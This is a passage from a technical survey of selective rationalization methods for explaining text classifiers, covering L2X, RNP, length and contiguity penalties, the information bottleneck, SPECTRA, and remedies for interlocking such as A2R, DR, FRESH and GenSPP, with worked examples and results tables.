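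Their first theorem interprets the best rule in terms of messages. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the classifier's label to a receiver who has only the selected words. An efficient code gives short messages to likely labels, and the ideal length for a label with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The best selection for an input is the one that makes the average message shortest:

*S**(*x*) = the subset *S* that minimises E[log₂(1/*P*ₘ(*Y* | *x*_S)) | *x*]

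A classifier might give the review "lovely colour, dull taste" a 0.9 probability of being positive for look, while "lovely" alone would suggest 0.8 and "dull" alone 0.3. The average message is then 0.9 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.52 bits long with "lovely". This makes "lovely" the optimal one-word explanation, since the message would take 1.61 bits with "dull", more than the 1 bit needed with no words.

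The proof considers each input separately. If a rule picks the subset with the shortest message for every input, its average message length over all inputs is also the shortest possible, so it maximises the mutual information. A rule that picks a worse subset for any appreciable share of inputs has a longer average message and so captures less information. The proof assumes that *P*ₘ(*Y* | *x*_S) is the same whichever rule chose the subset, so it ignores any information about *Y* that the choice itself might carry.

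In practice, Chen and colleagues could not calculate *P*ₘ(*Y* | *x*_S) either. Estimating it separately for every possible subset would be infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick ten words from a 400-word review. They instead used a single network that receives the input with zeros in place of the unselected features, and trained it together with the selector to maximise the lower bound. This arrangement is almost the same as RNP's, with the selector as the generator and the approximating network as the predictor.

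The important difference between L2X and RNP is that *Y* is the output of the classifier under study in L2X, but the label in the data in RNP. Because the classifier provides the targets, L2X can learn from unlabelled texts. The two methods also have different goals when the classifier is wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a negative review of a Barbra Streisand film that also praises her acting and singing. The classifier called the review positive. L2X has to find the sentence that best predicts "positive", whereas a model trained like RNP would look for text that accounts for "negative".

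L2X also loses the guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the output, because the classifier it explains reads every word. The selected words are a good basis for predicting the classifier's output, but they may not be the only words that affected it.

Chang and colleagues use both meanings of *Y*. They call it the model's output when they introduce the criterion, but in their leading example it is a reviewer's score for the smell of a beer. The derivation is valid for both meanings.

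### How well L2X recovered the right features

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on artificial data, where the correct answer is known. Each input was a list of random numbers, and a formula turned a few of them into the probability of a label. They trained a neural network on each dataset, used L2X and several other methods to explain the network, and checked how highly each method ranked the numbers the formula used.

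One dataset shows why mutual information between the label and a whole selection of features is more useful than a score for each feature. The label depended on the product of two numbers, so it tended to be positive when their signs matched. Neither number is informative about the label on its own, but together they contain all the available information. L2X shared first place on this dataset with DeepLIFT and SHAP, which score each feature separately. In another dataset, one number determined which group of four others affected the label. L2X did best on this dataset and on a third that used a complicated sum of four terms, while all the methods were close to perfect on the fourth dataset. In every case, Chen and colleagues told L2X how many features to look for.

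Later tests of L2X were less favourable. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, and Ellinson and colleagues used the same three problems, in which each input had eleven numbers and one of them determined which of the others mattered. They had L2X explain the labels themselves, whereas Chen and colleagues had it explain a trained network.

| Test of L2X on three switching problems | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
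|---|---|---|
| Jethani and colleagues | 79–81% | 19–22% |
| Ellinson and colleagues | 44–53% | 47–65% |

Ellinson and colleagues had L2X select five of the eleven numbers, so random picks would find 45% of the relevant ones on average. L2X did barely better than that in their test. Both tests used the same criterion, and the gap is most likely due to training. Jethani and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data, whereas a typical L2X run by Ellinson and colleagues took three seconds. Both teams were also promoting a rival method. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against mutual information as a goal, but they show that a trained selector can fall far short of it.

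### Ten words from a film review

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 film reviews averaging 231 words. It was about 90% accurate. L2X then selected ten words from each test review. When the classifier received only those words, with zeros for the rest, it gave the same label as it had for the full review in 90.8% of cases.

This agreement gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If the classifier's labels are split evenly between two classes and a guess is right for a share *a* of them, the text used to make the guess must carry at least 1 − *a* log₂(1/*a*) − (1 − *a*) log₂(1/(1 − *a*)) bits of information about the label. For 90.8% agreement, about 4% of the words carry at least 0.56 bits, more than half of the 1 bit needed to determine the label.

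Jethani and colleagues object to this kind of test because the classifier was trained only on complete reviews, whereas the test inputs are almost entirely zeros. Its output on these inputs may not reflect how it uses the ten words in a full review. The objection seems right, but we cannot tell from it whether the 90.8% is too high or too low.

Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to crowd workers and asked them to guess the sentiment. Over 500 reviews, the workers' guesses matched the classifier's label 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the original reviews. This is impressive, but reviews that seemed neutral from the ten words counted as neither positive nor negative, which may have raised the score if they were excluded from the calculation. Chen and colleagues report no human scores for ten words chosen at random or by another method, and ten strongly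 worded adjectives from a film review might do nearly as well.

In a second experiment, L2X selected one sentence per review to explain a different classifier. Reviews had about eleven sentences on average. The classifier kept its label about 85% of the time with only the selected sentence, and people agreed with the label 77.4% of the time. A sentence is usually longer than ten words but comes from only one part of the review, which may be why both figures are lower. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the classifier gave its original answer 95.8% of the time with only the four patches L2X selected from the 49 in each image.

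### What the equivalence assumes

The argument that accurate prediction maximises mutual information holds exactly for the best possible predictor, averaged over all reviews that could occur. Chang and colleagues state that the theory applies to a real model only with enough training data, a predictor with enough representational power, and training that reaches the global optimum.

Without enough data, the cross-entropy on the training set can be far too low. In an experiment on beer aroma, Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for helping the predictor, and then trained a predictor on these more or less random fragments. It reached an accuracy of about 95% on the training reviews. If this accuracy held for reviews in general, the formula above would give at least 0.71 bits of information. But it did not carry over to new reviews,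 and a predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. The 58% may be somewhat too low, since that predictor had not been trained on fragments, but the first predictor had clearly learned chance patterns in the training set. The lower bound holds for the average loss over all reviews, which the training loss can underestimate, so only the loss on held-out reviews can show that the fragments carry information.

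The predictor also has to be able to use the information that the words contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original does, because unlimited computation could decode it, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. They define usable information by limiting the predictor to a family *V*:

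*I*_V(*Z* → *Y*) = (lowest cross-entropy in *V* without *Z*) − (lowest cross-entropy in *V* with *Z*)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a real network, joint training can at best maximise usable information. For instance, L2X's predictor for the film reviews averaged the vectors of the selected words. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same average, so the predictor gives both the same output, although their word order gives them opposite meanings.

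When the predictor is limited, a selection can carry more usable information than the full text. Xu and colleagues show that computation can create usable information, as decryption does for a human reader. A generator that uses context can do some of the computation for a weak predictor, for example by selecting the one "pleasant" that refers to colour. The predictor may then predict the label better from the rationale than from the whole review. This helps the classifier, but it also makes the rationale's score depend partly on what the generator inferred from words that the reader does not see.

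A larger predictor family brings usable information closer to mutual information, but it also needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound depends on the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many reviews would halve it. The predictor that learned from random fragments, for example, was too strong for the amount of data it had.

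The last assumption is that training reaches the global optimum of the joint loss. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) states that a generator at this optimum also solves the MMI problem if both networks are powerful enough. But gradient descent can stop short of it. Suppose the generator can select either "lovely", which agrees with the label 80% of the time, or "crisp", which agrees 75% of the time. The predictor has trained on "crisp" often and correctly outputs 0.75, which gives a lower bound of 0.189 bits on the mutual information. It has rarely trained on "lovely" and outputs only 0.6, which gives a lower bound of 0.146 bits. The generator therefore gets a lower loss by selecting "crisp", although "lovely" carries almost 50% more information about the label.

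Even a perfect solution would only maximise mutual information, which measures association. A misleading cue therefore scores as high as a real reason if both predict the label equally well.

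## How are the length and contiguity of a rationale controlled?

No part of a text carries more information about the label than the whole, so the MMI criterion needs a separate limit on rationale length. Researchers have to choose this limit because the criterion doesn't determine it, and they have tried several kinds.

### A price for each word and each break

Lei and colleagues add this penalty to RNP's cost:

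Ω(*M*) = λ₁ Σ *m*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁|

The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts transitions, the places where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. A phrase in the middle of a text has two transitions, however long it is. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

Take the ten-word sentence "pours a lovely ruby colour but the taste is dull". These are the costs of selecting three words, in units of λ₁:

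| Selected words | Mask | Transitions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely ruby colour | 0011100000 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| lovely ruby / taste | 0011000100 | 4 | 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 |
| lovely / colour / dull | 0010100001 | 5 | 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 |
| lovely / colour / taste | 0010100100 | 6 | 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 |

Selecting three isolated words inside the sentence incurs more than twice the penalty of selecting one phrase. A selection that ends with "dull" has one fewer transition because "dull" is the last word.

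The penalty can also be lower for a longer selection than for a shorter one. Selecting "lovely" and "colour" on their own gives a penalty of 10 units, and adding "ruby" between them lowers it to 7. Filling a gap adds one unit per word and removes four in total, so filling a gap of up to three words lowers the penalty even if those words have nothing to do with the label.

Lei and colleagues used values of λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At 0.0003, adding a word to the end of a phrase lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0003, and an isolated word has to reduce it by more than 0.0015. For comparison, the full-text model's average error was 0.0087.

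Because each selected word adds to the penalty, a review with a long reason can get a longer rationale than a review with a short one. But nobody knows in advance what length a given λ₁ will produce. Lei and colleagues tried several values and kept the runs whose rationales were a suitable length. For the AskUbuntu questions, where they used a different loss, they needed values of 0.008 to 0.015. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) rebuilt RNP with three gradient estimators and found the search for good settings cumbersome. These models tended to select either the whole text or nothing.

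### Setting the length directly

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, wanted more precise control and replaced the price per word with a target. Liu and colleagues describe this form as the most widely used, and write it as

Ω(*M*) = λ₁ |(1/*l*) Σ *m*ₜ − *s*| + λ₂ Σ |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁|

where *l* is the number of words in the text and *s* is the target share. With a target of 10%, the ideal length for a 120-word review is 12 words, and selecting 8 words is as bad as selecting 16. A generator that has found eight good words can therefore lower its penalty by adding four more, relevant or not. The cheapest place to add them is next to an existing phrase, where they create no new transitions.

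Chang and colleagues noticed this kind of padding in their 2019 model, which learns to find evidence for whichever label it is given. On beer aroma, it sometimes filled its quota with praise or criticism of another aspect. They suggest this partly explains why its precision was only 50.3%, compared with 70.5% for RNP. But RNP was trained under the same kind of quota, so the quota cannot fully explain the gap.

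The 2019 formula averages the selected share over all texts before comparing it with the target. If the target is 10%, a review with 5% selected and another with 15% selected would together incur no length penalty. Liu and colleagues print a version that calculates the penalty separately for each review, so both would be penalized.

A one-sided limit avoids the pressure to pad. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses two:

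max(Σ *m*ₜ − *s*, 0) and max(Σ |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁| − *c*, 0)

Here *s* is a number of words and *c* is a number of transitions. (The paper prints *c* inside the sum, where any value of 1 or more would make the term zero.) In an experiment on sentences about a beer's appearance, the models selected an average of eight words in four pieces. Below the limits the penalty is zero, so it doesn't push the generator to add filler, but it also doesn't push it to remove irrelevant words that do no harm.

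The length can also be part of the selection rule itself. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues have the generator score every possible starting position and select a single chunk of fixed length from the best one:

*n** = the position with the highest score, and *m*ₙ = 1 for *n** ≤ *n* ≤ *n** + *k* − 1

where *k* is the length of the chunk. A 126-word review has only 107 possible 20-word chunks, compared with 2¹²⁶ unrestricted masks. Chang and colleagues chose this rule for the beer reviews because RNP and another baseline did much worse with the target-share penalty. They suspect that the strong correlations between aspects in their training data were to blame.

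Other models fix the number of words but let them fall anywhere, as L2X does with its *k* highest-scoring words. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced LimitedInk, a model of this type that produces rationales of any chosen length. Its masks are soft during training, so a penalty sorts the mask values from high to low and compares them with a list of *k* ones followed by zeros. With *k* = 2, for example, the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 are compared with 1, 1, 0 and 0. Closing these differences gives the right number of words and pushes each mask value close to 0 or 1. A penalty on transitions between selected and unselected words encourages the model to choose phrases.

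### The information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, make brevity part of the objective instead of adding a limit to it. The information bottleneck is an older principle for compressing data while keeping what matters for a prediction. It minimises

*I*(*X*; *Z*) − β *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

The first term is the information the rationale retains about the text, the second is the information it provides about the label, and β sets their relative importance. MMI uses only the second term.

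Neither term is easy to calculate, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise an approximation based on an upper bound:

E[−log *q*(*Y* | *Z*)] + β Σ KL(*p*(*m*ⱼ | *X*) ‖ π), summed over sentences *j*

The first part is the usual prediction loss, and β now multiplies the compression term. Their model selects whole sentences, and π is a probability of selection that the researchers fix in advance. If the generator selects a sentence with probability θ, its divergence from π is

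KL = θ log₂(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log₂((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, this penalty is 0 bits at θ = 0.2, 0.32 bits at θ = 0 and 2.32 bits at θ = 1. A sentence that doesn't affect the prediction should therefore settle at a probability of 0.2. Its probability will approach 1 only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The divergence is only loosely linked to the original principle because it limits how much the mask depends on the text, not how much information the selected words contain. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that a mask of all ones is independent of the text but passes on every word. They rule it out by keeping π below 0.5, so the rationale's brevity comes mostly from a value they choose.

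The method does control length well. Paranjape and colleagues compared it with a one-sided limit on five tasks from the ERASER benchmark:

| Task | Target share of sentences | One-sided limit | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 4% | 22% |
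| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 10% | 20% |

When a rationale is shorter than a one-sided limit, only the prediction loss can push the model to add sentences, and on BoolQ the model ended up selecting only a fifth of the sentences it was allowed. The bottleneck model also agreed better with human annotations, by 1.1 to 4.7 points of F1 across these tasks and the beer reviews. Both models kept the same share of top-ranked sentences at test time, so the gain came from better ranking, not from a difference in length.

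Paranjape and colleagues also trained a model with no length limit. Its prediction score on film reviews was 78.2, compared with 84.0 for the bottleneck model and 91.0 for a model that read everything. Removing the limit probably made predictions worse because the model could still keep only its top-ranked sentences at test time, and so had to predict from much less text than it had seen in training.

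### Searching for the best mask

SPECTRA, the model that Guerreiro and Martins propose, removes the random draw. The generator gives each word a score *a*ₜ, and the program looks for the mask with the highest total

Σ *a*ₜ*m*ₜ + Σ *r*ₜ*m*ₜ*m*ₜ₊₁, subject to Σ *m*ₜ ≤ *B*

where *r*ₜ is a bonus for selecting two neighbouring words and *B* is the word budget. In the ten-word sentence, suppose the scores are 1.0 for "lovely", 0.1 for "ruby", 0.8 for "colour", 0.6 for "taste" and 0 for the rest, with a budget of three words. Without a bonus, the best mask is "lovely", "colour" and "taste", with a total of 2.4. With a bonus of 0.5 per pair, "lovely ruby colour" wins with 2.9.

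The bonus is closely related to the 2016 penalty. When each *m*ₜ is 0 or 1, |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁| equals *m*ₜ + *m*ₜ₋₁ − 2*m*ₜ*m*ₜ₋₁. Except at the ends of the text, a penalty of λ₂ per transition therefore equals a penalty of 2λ₂ per selected word minus a bonus of 2λ₂ for each pair of adjacent selected words.

The program moves through the text once instead of trying every mask. At each word, it records the best total for each number of words selected so far, once with the current word selected and once without. For a 126-word review and a budget of 13, that is only about 3,500 combinations.

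Searching for the single best mask would again block the gradient, so SPECTRA allows mask values between 0 and 1 and subtracts half the sum of their squares from the total. The solution then changes continuously with the scores, so backpropagation works without sampling. Many values are still exactly 0, but selected words can have partial weights, as they can in the model of Bastings and colleagues.

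The main benefit is stability across runs. On the beer reviews, SPECTRA's average F1 against human annotations was 61%, and its five runs ranged from 56% to 68%. The Bastings model averaged 37%, with runs from 0% to 90%. Its rationales were supposed to contain 10% of the words, but their average length varied between runs from 0% to 17%. On hotel reviews, however, the Bastings model had a higher F1 than SPECTRA, 52% against 37%.

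### How the chosen length changes the scores

Liu and colleagues trained RNP with target lengths of 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. The table gives its F1 at each target length. The number in brackets is the best F1 any model could achieve with the share of words RNP actually selected. If people marked a share *A* of the words and the model selected a share *S*, that maximum is 2 × min(*S*, *A*) / (*S* + *A*).

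| Aspect | Share marked by people | F1 at about 10% | F1 at about 20% | F1 at about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 18.5% | 60.0 (76) | 73.5 (95) | 70.3 (74) |
| Beer aroma | 15.6% | 43.5 (71) | 67.7 (89) | 53.9 (68) |
| Beer palate | 12.4% | 52.4 (90) | 47.0 (77) | 34.0 (60) |
| Hotel location | 8.5% | 51.4 (92) | 47.0 (59) | 28.2 (45) |
| Hotel service | 11.5% | 43.1 (94) | 40.4 (73) | 21.1 (55) |
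| Hotel cleanliness | 8.9% | 35.6 (95) | 30.1 (60) | 23.2 (46) |

In every row, F1 is highest at the rationale length closest to the share of the text that people marked. On palate, F1 falls by 18 points between 10% and 30%, but RNP achieves 58%, 61% and 57% of the maximum possible F1 at the three lengths. Most of the drop therefore comes from the length itself, because the extra words cannot all be right.

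Length also affects what the model learns. On palate, recall fell from 60.8% to 56.7% when the target rose from 20% to 30%, so RNP selected more words but found fewer of the marked ones. For hotel service, the runs also became less consistent, with the standard deviation of F1 rising from 0.5 points at 10% to 11.9 at 30%. A higher target may give the generator more ways to predict the label without the right passage. But a low target can also produce inconsistent runs. RNP's largest standard deviation in the table, 21.7 points, is for aroma at 10%.

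Fixed chunks show the opposite pattern. In Chang and colleagues' 2020 experiments on beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, RNP's F1 for aroma rose from 20.3% with 10 words to 48.0% with 30. Its precision also rose, from 30.3% to 40.0%, so the improvement did not come only from longer chunks covering more of the marked text.

Which model looks better can depend on the rationale length. For hotel service, RNP beats Inter_RAT, a method meant to resist misleading correlations, by 10.7 points at a length of 10% but trails it by 7.6 points at 30%. A comparison at a single length is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

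The best rationale length for prediction can also differ from the best length for agreement with annotators. On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues found that longer rationales improved predictions but agreed less with the short passages people had marked. Shen and colleagues trained LimitedInk at five lengths from 10% to 50%, and on four of five datasets it predicted best at 40% or 50%. Researchers who want a high F1 can instead set the length from the annotations. Paranjape and colleagues suggest estimating π this way, and they tuned their models on agreement with human rationales in the development set. Such a model still benefits from the annotations, even though it trains without marked words.

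Shen and colleagues also tested which length helps readers. Crowd workers guessed the sentiment of 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly, seeing either only the words it selected or randomly chosen words of the same total length. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's words and 63% with random ones. LimitedInk did better at greater lengths, and its gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. The study covers one model and one dataset, but it contradicts the assumption of Lei and colleagues that a short selection is interpretable.

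### Short, long and scattered reasons

A rationale length that is right on average can be wrong for almost every text. In the hotel review where annotators marked only "good location", a 10% quota on a text of average length would make the model select about 16 words. Even if the model found both marked words, the other 14 or so would count as errors, and its F1 could not exceed about 22%.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* includes the reverse case, a 20-word review almost entirely about how bad a beer looks. The reviewer calls it cloudy, full of sediment and gross, like swamp water, with no head and no lacing. A 10% quota would allow two words. A single chunk could not include all the complaints, although they all support the low rating.

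Some rationales depend on words in different places. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to identify the relation between "viruses" and "infections" in a sentence about avian influenza. RNP selected "viruses, only four have caused", which leaves out "infections". The paper's own model selected two separate pieces that together covered both terms.

In principle, a penalty for each selected word best suits this variety in length, since a word stays only if it improves the prediction enough. One-sided limits and SPECTRA's budget at least permit short rationales. Paranjape and colleagues argue that the bottleneck also adapts to each text, because the number of selected sentences varied more than under the one-sided limit. This is weak evidence, because the bottleneck model selected more sentences on average, and random sampling alone usually makes a larger number vary more. In any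 case, at test time they keep a fixed share of each text, which makes models easier to compare but discards any length differences the generator has learned.

### Do reasons come in unbroken phrases?

The linguistic argument for contiguity is that keeping neighbouring words together makes a rationale less likely to omit words needed to understand it. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that selects "life-affirming" but omits the "not" before it, which reverses the meaning. In the swamp-water review, RNP selected "no" twice without "head" or "lacing", leaving a reader to guess what was missing.

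A rationale does not necessarily have to be a single phrase. Guerreiro and Martins tested their reimplementations of RNP with two selection rules. One took the highest-scoring words anywhere in the text, and the other took the best single phrase of the same length. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for agreement with annotators on beer reviews and for label prediction on IMDB film reviews.

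| Training method | Beer, separate words | Beer, one phrase | Films, separate words | Films, one phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 19 | 35 | 84 | 65 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 17 | 41 | 82 | 76 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 27 | 42 | 74 | 72 |

Rationales limited to a single phrase agreed much better with the beer annotations, but those annotations mark entire sentences, which favours unbroken selections. Beer reviewers also often cover an aspect in one sentence, so a single phrase is a reasonable guess for this dataset. On the film reviews, requiring a single phrase made predictions worse with every training method, apparently because the most predictive words are spread through the text and one phrase leaves some of them out.

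The remaining argument for contiguity is that phrases are easier to read than separate words. Guerreiro and Martins cite earlier work that gives some evidence for this, but the experiments with readers do not settle it. People who saw ten separate words chosen by L2X guessed the sentiment of film reviews correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 61% for people who saw LimitedInk's selections of 10% of the text, even though LimitedInk penalized broken phrases. The two studies used different reviews and models, and neither compared separate words with phrases of the same total length.

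## Why does joint training get stuck on poor selections?

As the example of "lovely" and "crisp" showed, a generator can settle on the wrong words because the predictor has been trained too little on better ones. The longer this continues, the more the predictor adapts to the poor selection, and the less the generator gains by changing it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem interlocking.

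### Two sentences and a trap

The paper explains the problem with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. Suppose a beer review has one sentence about smell and one about colour, and the label is the smell rating. The colour sentence helps a little, since beers that look good tend to get good ratings for smell too. With these sentences filled in, the losses in the paper's example are:

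| | Predictor fitted to the smell sentence | Predictor fitted to the colour sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects the smell sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects the colour sentence | 20 | 2 |

The loss is lowest, at 1, when both networks use the smell sentence. But suppose early training has led both to use the colour sentence, with a loss of 2. If only the generator switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. The networks are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can lower the loss by changing its own choice alone.

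Changing the selection gradually does not help either. If the generator selects the smell sentence with probability *p*, and the predictor is whichever of the two does better, the average loss is

*L**(*p*) = min(*p* + 20(1 − *p*), 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*))

The loss is 2 at *p* = 0, rises to 7.3 at *p* = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at *p* = 1. Gradient descent that starts from a low *p* therefore moves back towards the colour sentence.

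The paper proves that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities if the predictor is the best possible one for each set of probabilities. This is because the average loss of any fixed predictor is a straight line in *p*, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. A concave curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points, so its low points are at the ends, where the generator always makes the same selection.

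Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them, because a straight line is also concave. If the predictor could learn both sentences without confusing them, its loss would be 1 on one and 2 on the other, and *L** would fall in a straight line from 2 to 1. The generator could still get stuck if the predictor had not yet learned to use the smell sentence, and the predictor learns slowly about a sentence it rarely receives.

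### A second predictor that reads everything

The paper's remedy, A2R ("attention-to-rationale"), adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through soft attention weights. Every sentence gets some weight, so this predictor keeps learning about sentences that a hard selection would leave out. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, an attention model's loss is convex and so has no poor local minima. One assumption is that the loss is convex in the attention weights for every possible setting of the predictor. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this, so the proof motivates the design but does not guarantee that it works.

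Attention alone would not solve the problem, because its loss is usually lowest when both sentences get some weight, and the poorer sentence can get more. A2R therefore ties the two kinds of selection together. The generator outputs one set of weights. The soft predictor applies them to the whole text, and the hard predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights. The training objectives are:

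- for the generator and the soft predictor, *L*(soft) + λ · JS
- for the hard predictor, *L*(hard) + λ · JS

*L* is a predictor's own loss, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictors' outputs differ. A2R discards the soft predictor after training, so the final predictions depend only on the rationale.

To test the remedy, the researchers induced interlocking. They trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then trained the whole network to predict aroma or palate. The opening sentence is usually about appearance and contains the marked text in no more than 0.5% of the test reviews.

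| Aspect | Passes on the opening sentence | RNP, F1 | A2R, F1 | RNP, opening sentence selected | A2R, opening sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

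RNP never recovered on palate, although in the worst case it still predicted 75.6% of the labels correctly. A2R recovered in part, except in the last row. The researchers repeated that run with λ set to 0, so that the generator learned from soft attention alone, but it still failed, with an F1 of 2.2%. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to unlearn the opening sentence.

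In a second test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review so that the mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The true rationale was still the better predictor, so any failure comes from training and not from the MMI criterion. At 80% agreement, RNP's F1 fell to 3.4% on aroma and 0.6% on palate, while A2R reached 53.2% and 43.5%.

The gains on unaltered beer reviews were much smaller. A2R raised F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% on aroma and from 51.0% to 58.0% on palate, and made no difference on appearance. There is some evidence that interlocking also occurs without such interference. When RNP was trained on aroma or palate, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of the reviews during the first seven passes.

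### Slowing the predictor down

If the predictor adapts too quickly to poor selections, a simpler remedy is to give it a lower learning rate than the generator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, call this method DR. Their argument uses the predictor's Lipschitz constant, *L*, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Take one rationale from a negative review and one from a positive review, and let the predictor's errors on them be ε₀ and ε₁. The distance *d* between the two rationales must then satisfy

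*d* ≥ (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) / *L*

If both errors are 0.1, the distance must be at least 0.4 when *L* is 2, but only 0.08 when *L* is 10. A predictor with a small *L* can therefore be accurate only if the generator selects clearly different text from positive and negative reviews. In the hotel reviews, the passages that people marked differed much more between the two classes than random selections did. Training the predictor slowly tends to keep *L* small.

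DR sets the predictor's learning rate to the generator's rate times the share of words selected, so if 18% of a review is selected, the predictor's rate is 18% of the generator's. Liu and colleagues have no theory behind this particular ratio, but the results do not depend much on it. They tested three slower predictor rates with five generator rates on three beer aspects, and 43 of the 45 combinations had a higher F1 than equal rates did. DR raised F1 from 73.2% to 84.5% on appearance, from 64.9% to 77.3% on aroma and from 61.5% to 67.4% on palate.

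DR also did well after the training on opening sentences, with an F1 of 61.0% on palate after 20 passes, where A2R had failed. Liu and colleagues took the RNP and A2R scores for this test from the earlier paper, whose models selected whole sentences, so the learning rate may not explain the entire difference. Their own RNP, trained without any remedy, also had a higher F1 on unaltered palate reviews than A2R had in its original paper, 61.5% against 58.0%, although A2R did better on aroma. Details of the set-up can therefore matter as much as A2R's extra predictor.

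DR adds almost no computation and needs no new modules. But the two networks still learn together, so slowing the predictor's learning makes them less likely to get stuck on poor selections, though it can still happen.

### Training the parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

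1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and give each word an importance score, from the classifier's attention weights or its gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring phrase of a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on these selections alone.

The scores do not have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the second classifier makes the final prediction and receives only the selected words. The table compares FRESH with a version of RNP rebuilt on BERT. It gives the label-prediction F1 (%) for the best version of each method, with the lowest and highest of five runs in brackets.

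| Task | Share of text | Full text | RNP | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 90 | 74 (47–84) | 81 (80–82) |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 (90–92) | 91 (90–91) |
| Medical trials | 10% | 73 | 53 (45–56) | 68 (59–73) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 (80–91) | 94 (93–95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 68 | 64 (61–65) | 67 (66–67) |

FRESH predicts better on four of the five tasks, and its results usually vary less between runs. It also doesn't require a search for penalty weights, which Jain and colleagues had to repeat for RNP whenever they changed the rationale length.

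The drawback is that the second classifier sends no training signal back to the selection step. If the importance scores miss a useful phrase, further training cannot recover it, so FRESH does not really search for the most informative selection. The choice of scores matters a good deal. On the film-review sentences, attention scores gave an F1 of 81% and gradients at most 70%. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) also found that the result depends on the scoring method. With a good method, DeepLIFT, the second classifier slightly outperformed a full-text model on Yelp reviews, at 97.1% against 96.9%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain why FRESH selected a particular passage.

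In another test, people tried to predict the label from the selected phrases. On film reviews, they were right 92% of the time with FRESH's phrases, 88% with RNP's and 84% with random ones. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69%, 57% and 65%. FRESH did best on both, but it beat random phrases of the same length by only 8 and 4 points.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, let predictions guide the selection without training the networks together. Their method, GenSPP, starts with a population of random generators. It freezes each generator, trains a predictor from scratch on its selections, and scores the pair. Generators with high scores are more likely to be kept and to exchange parameters with one another, and the resulting generators are then changed at random. Because each generator has its own predictor,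 what an earlier predictor learned cannot lower the score of a good selection.

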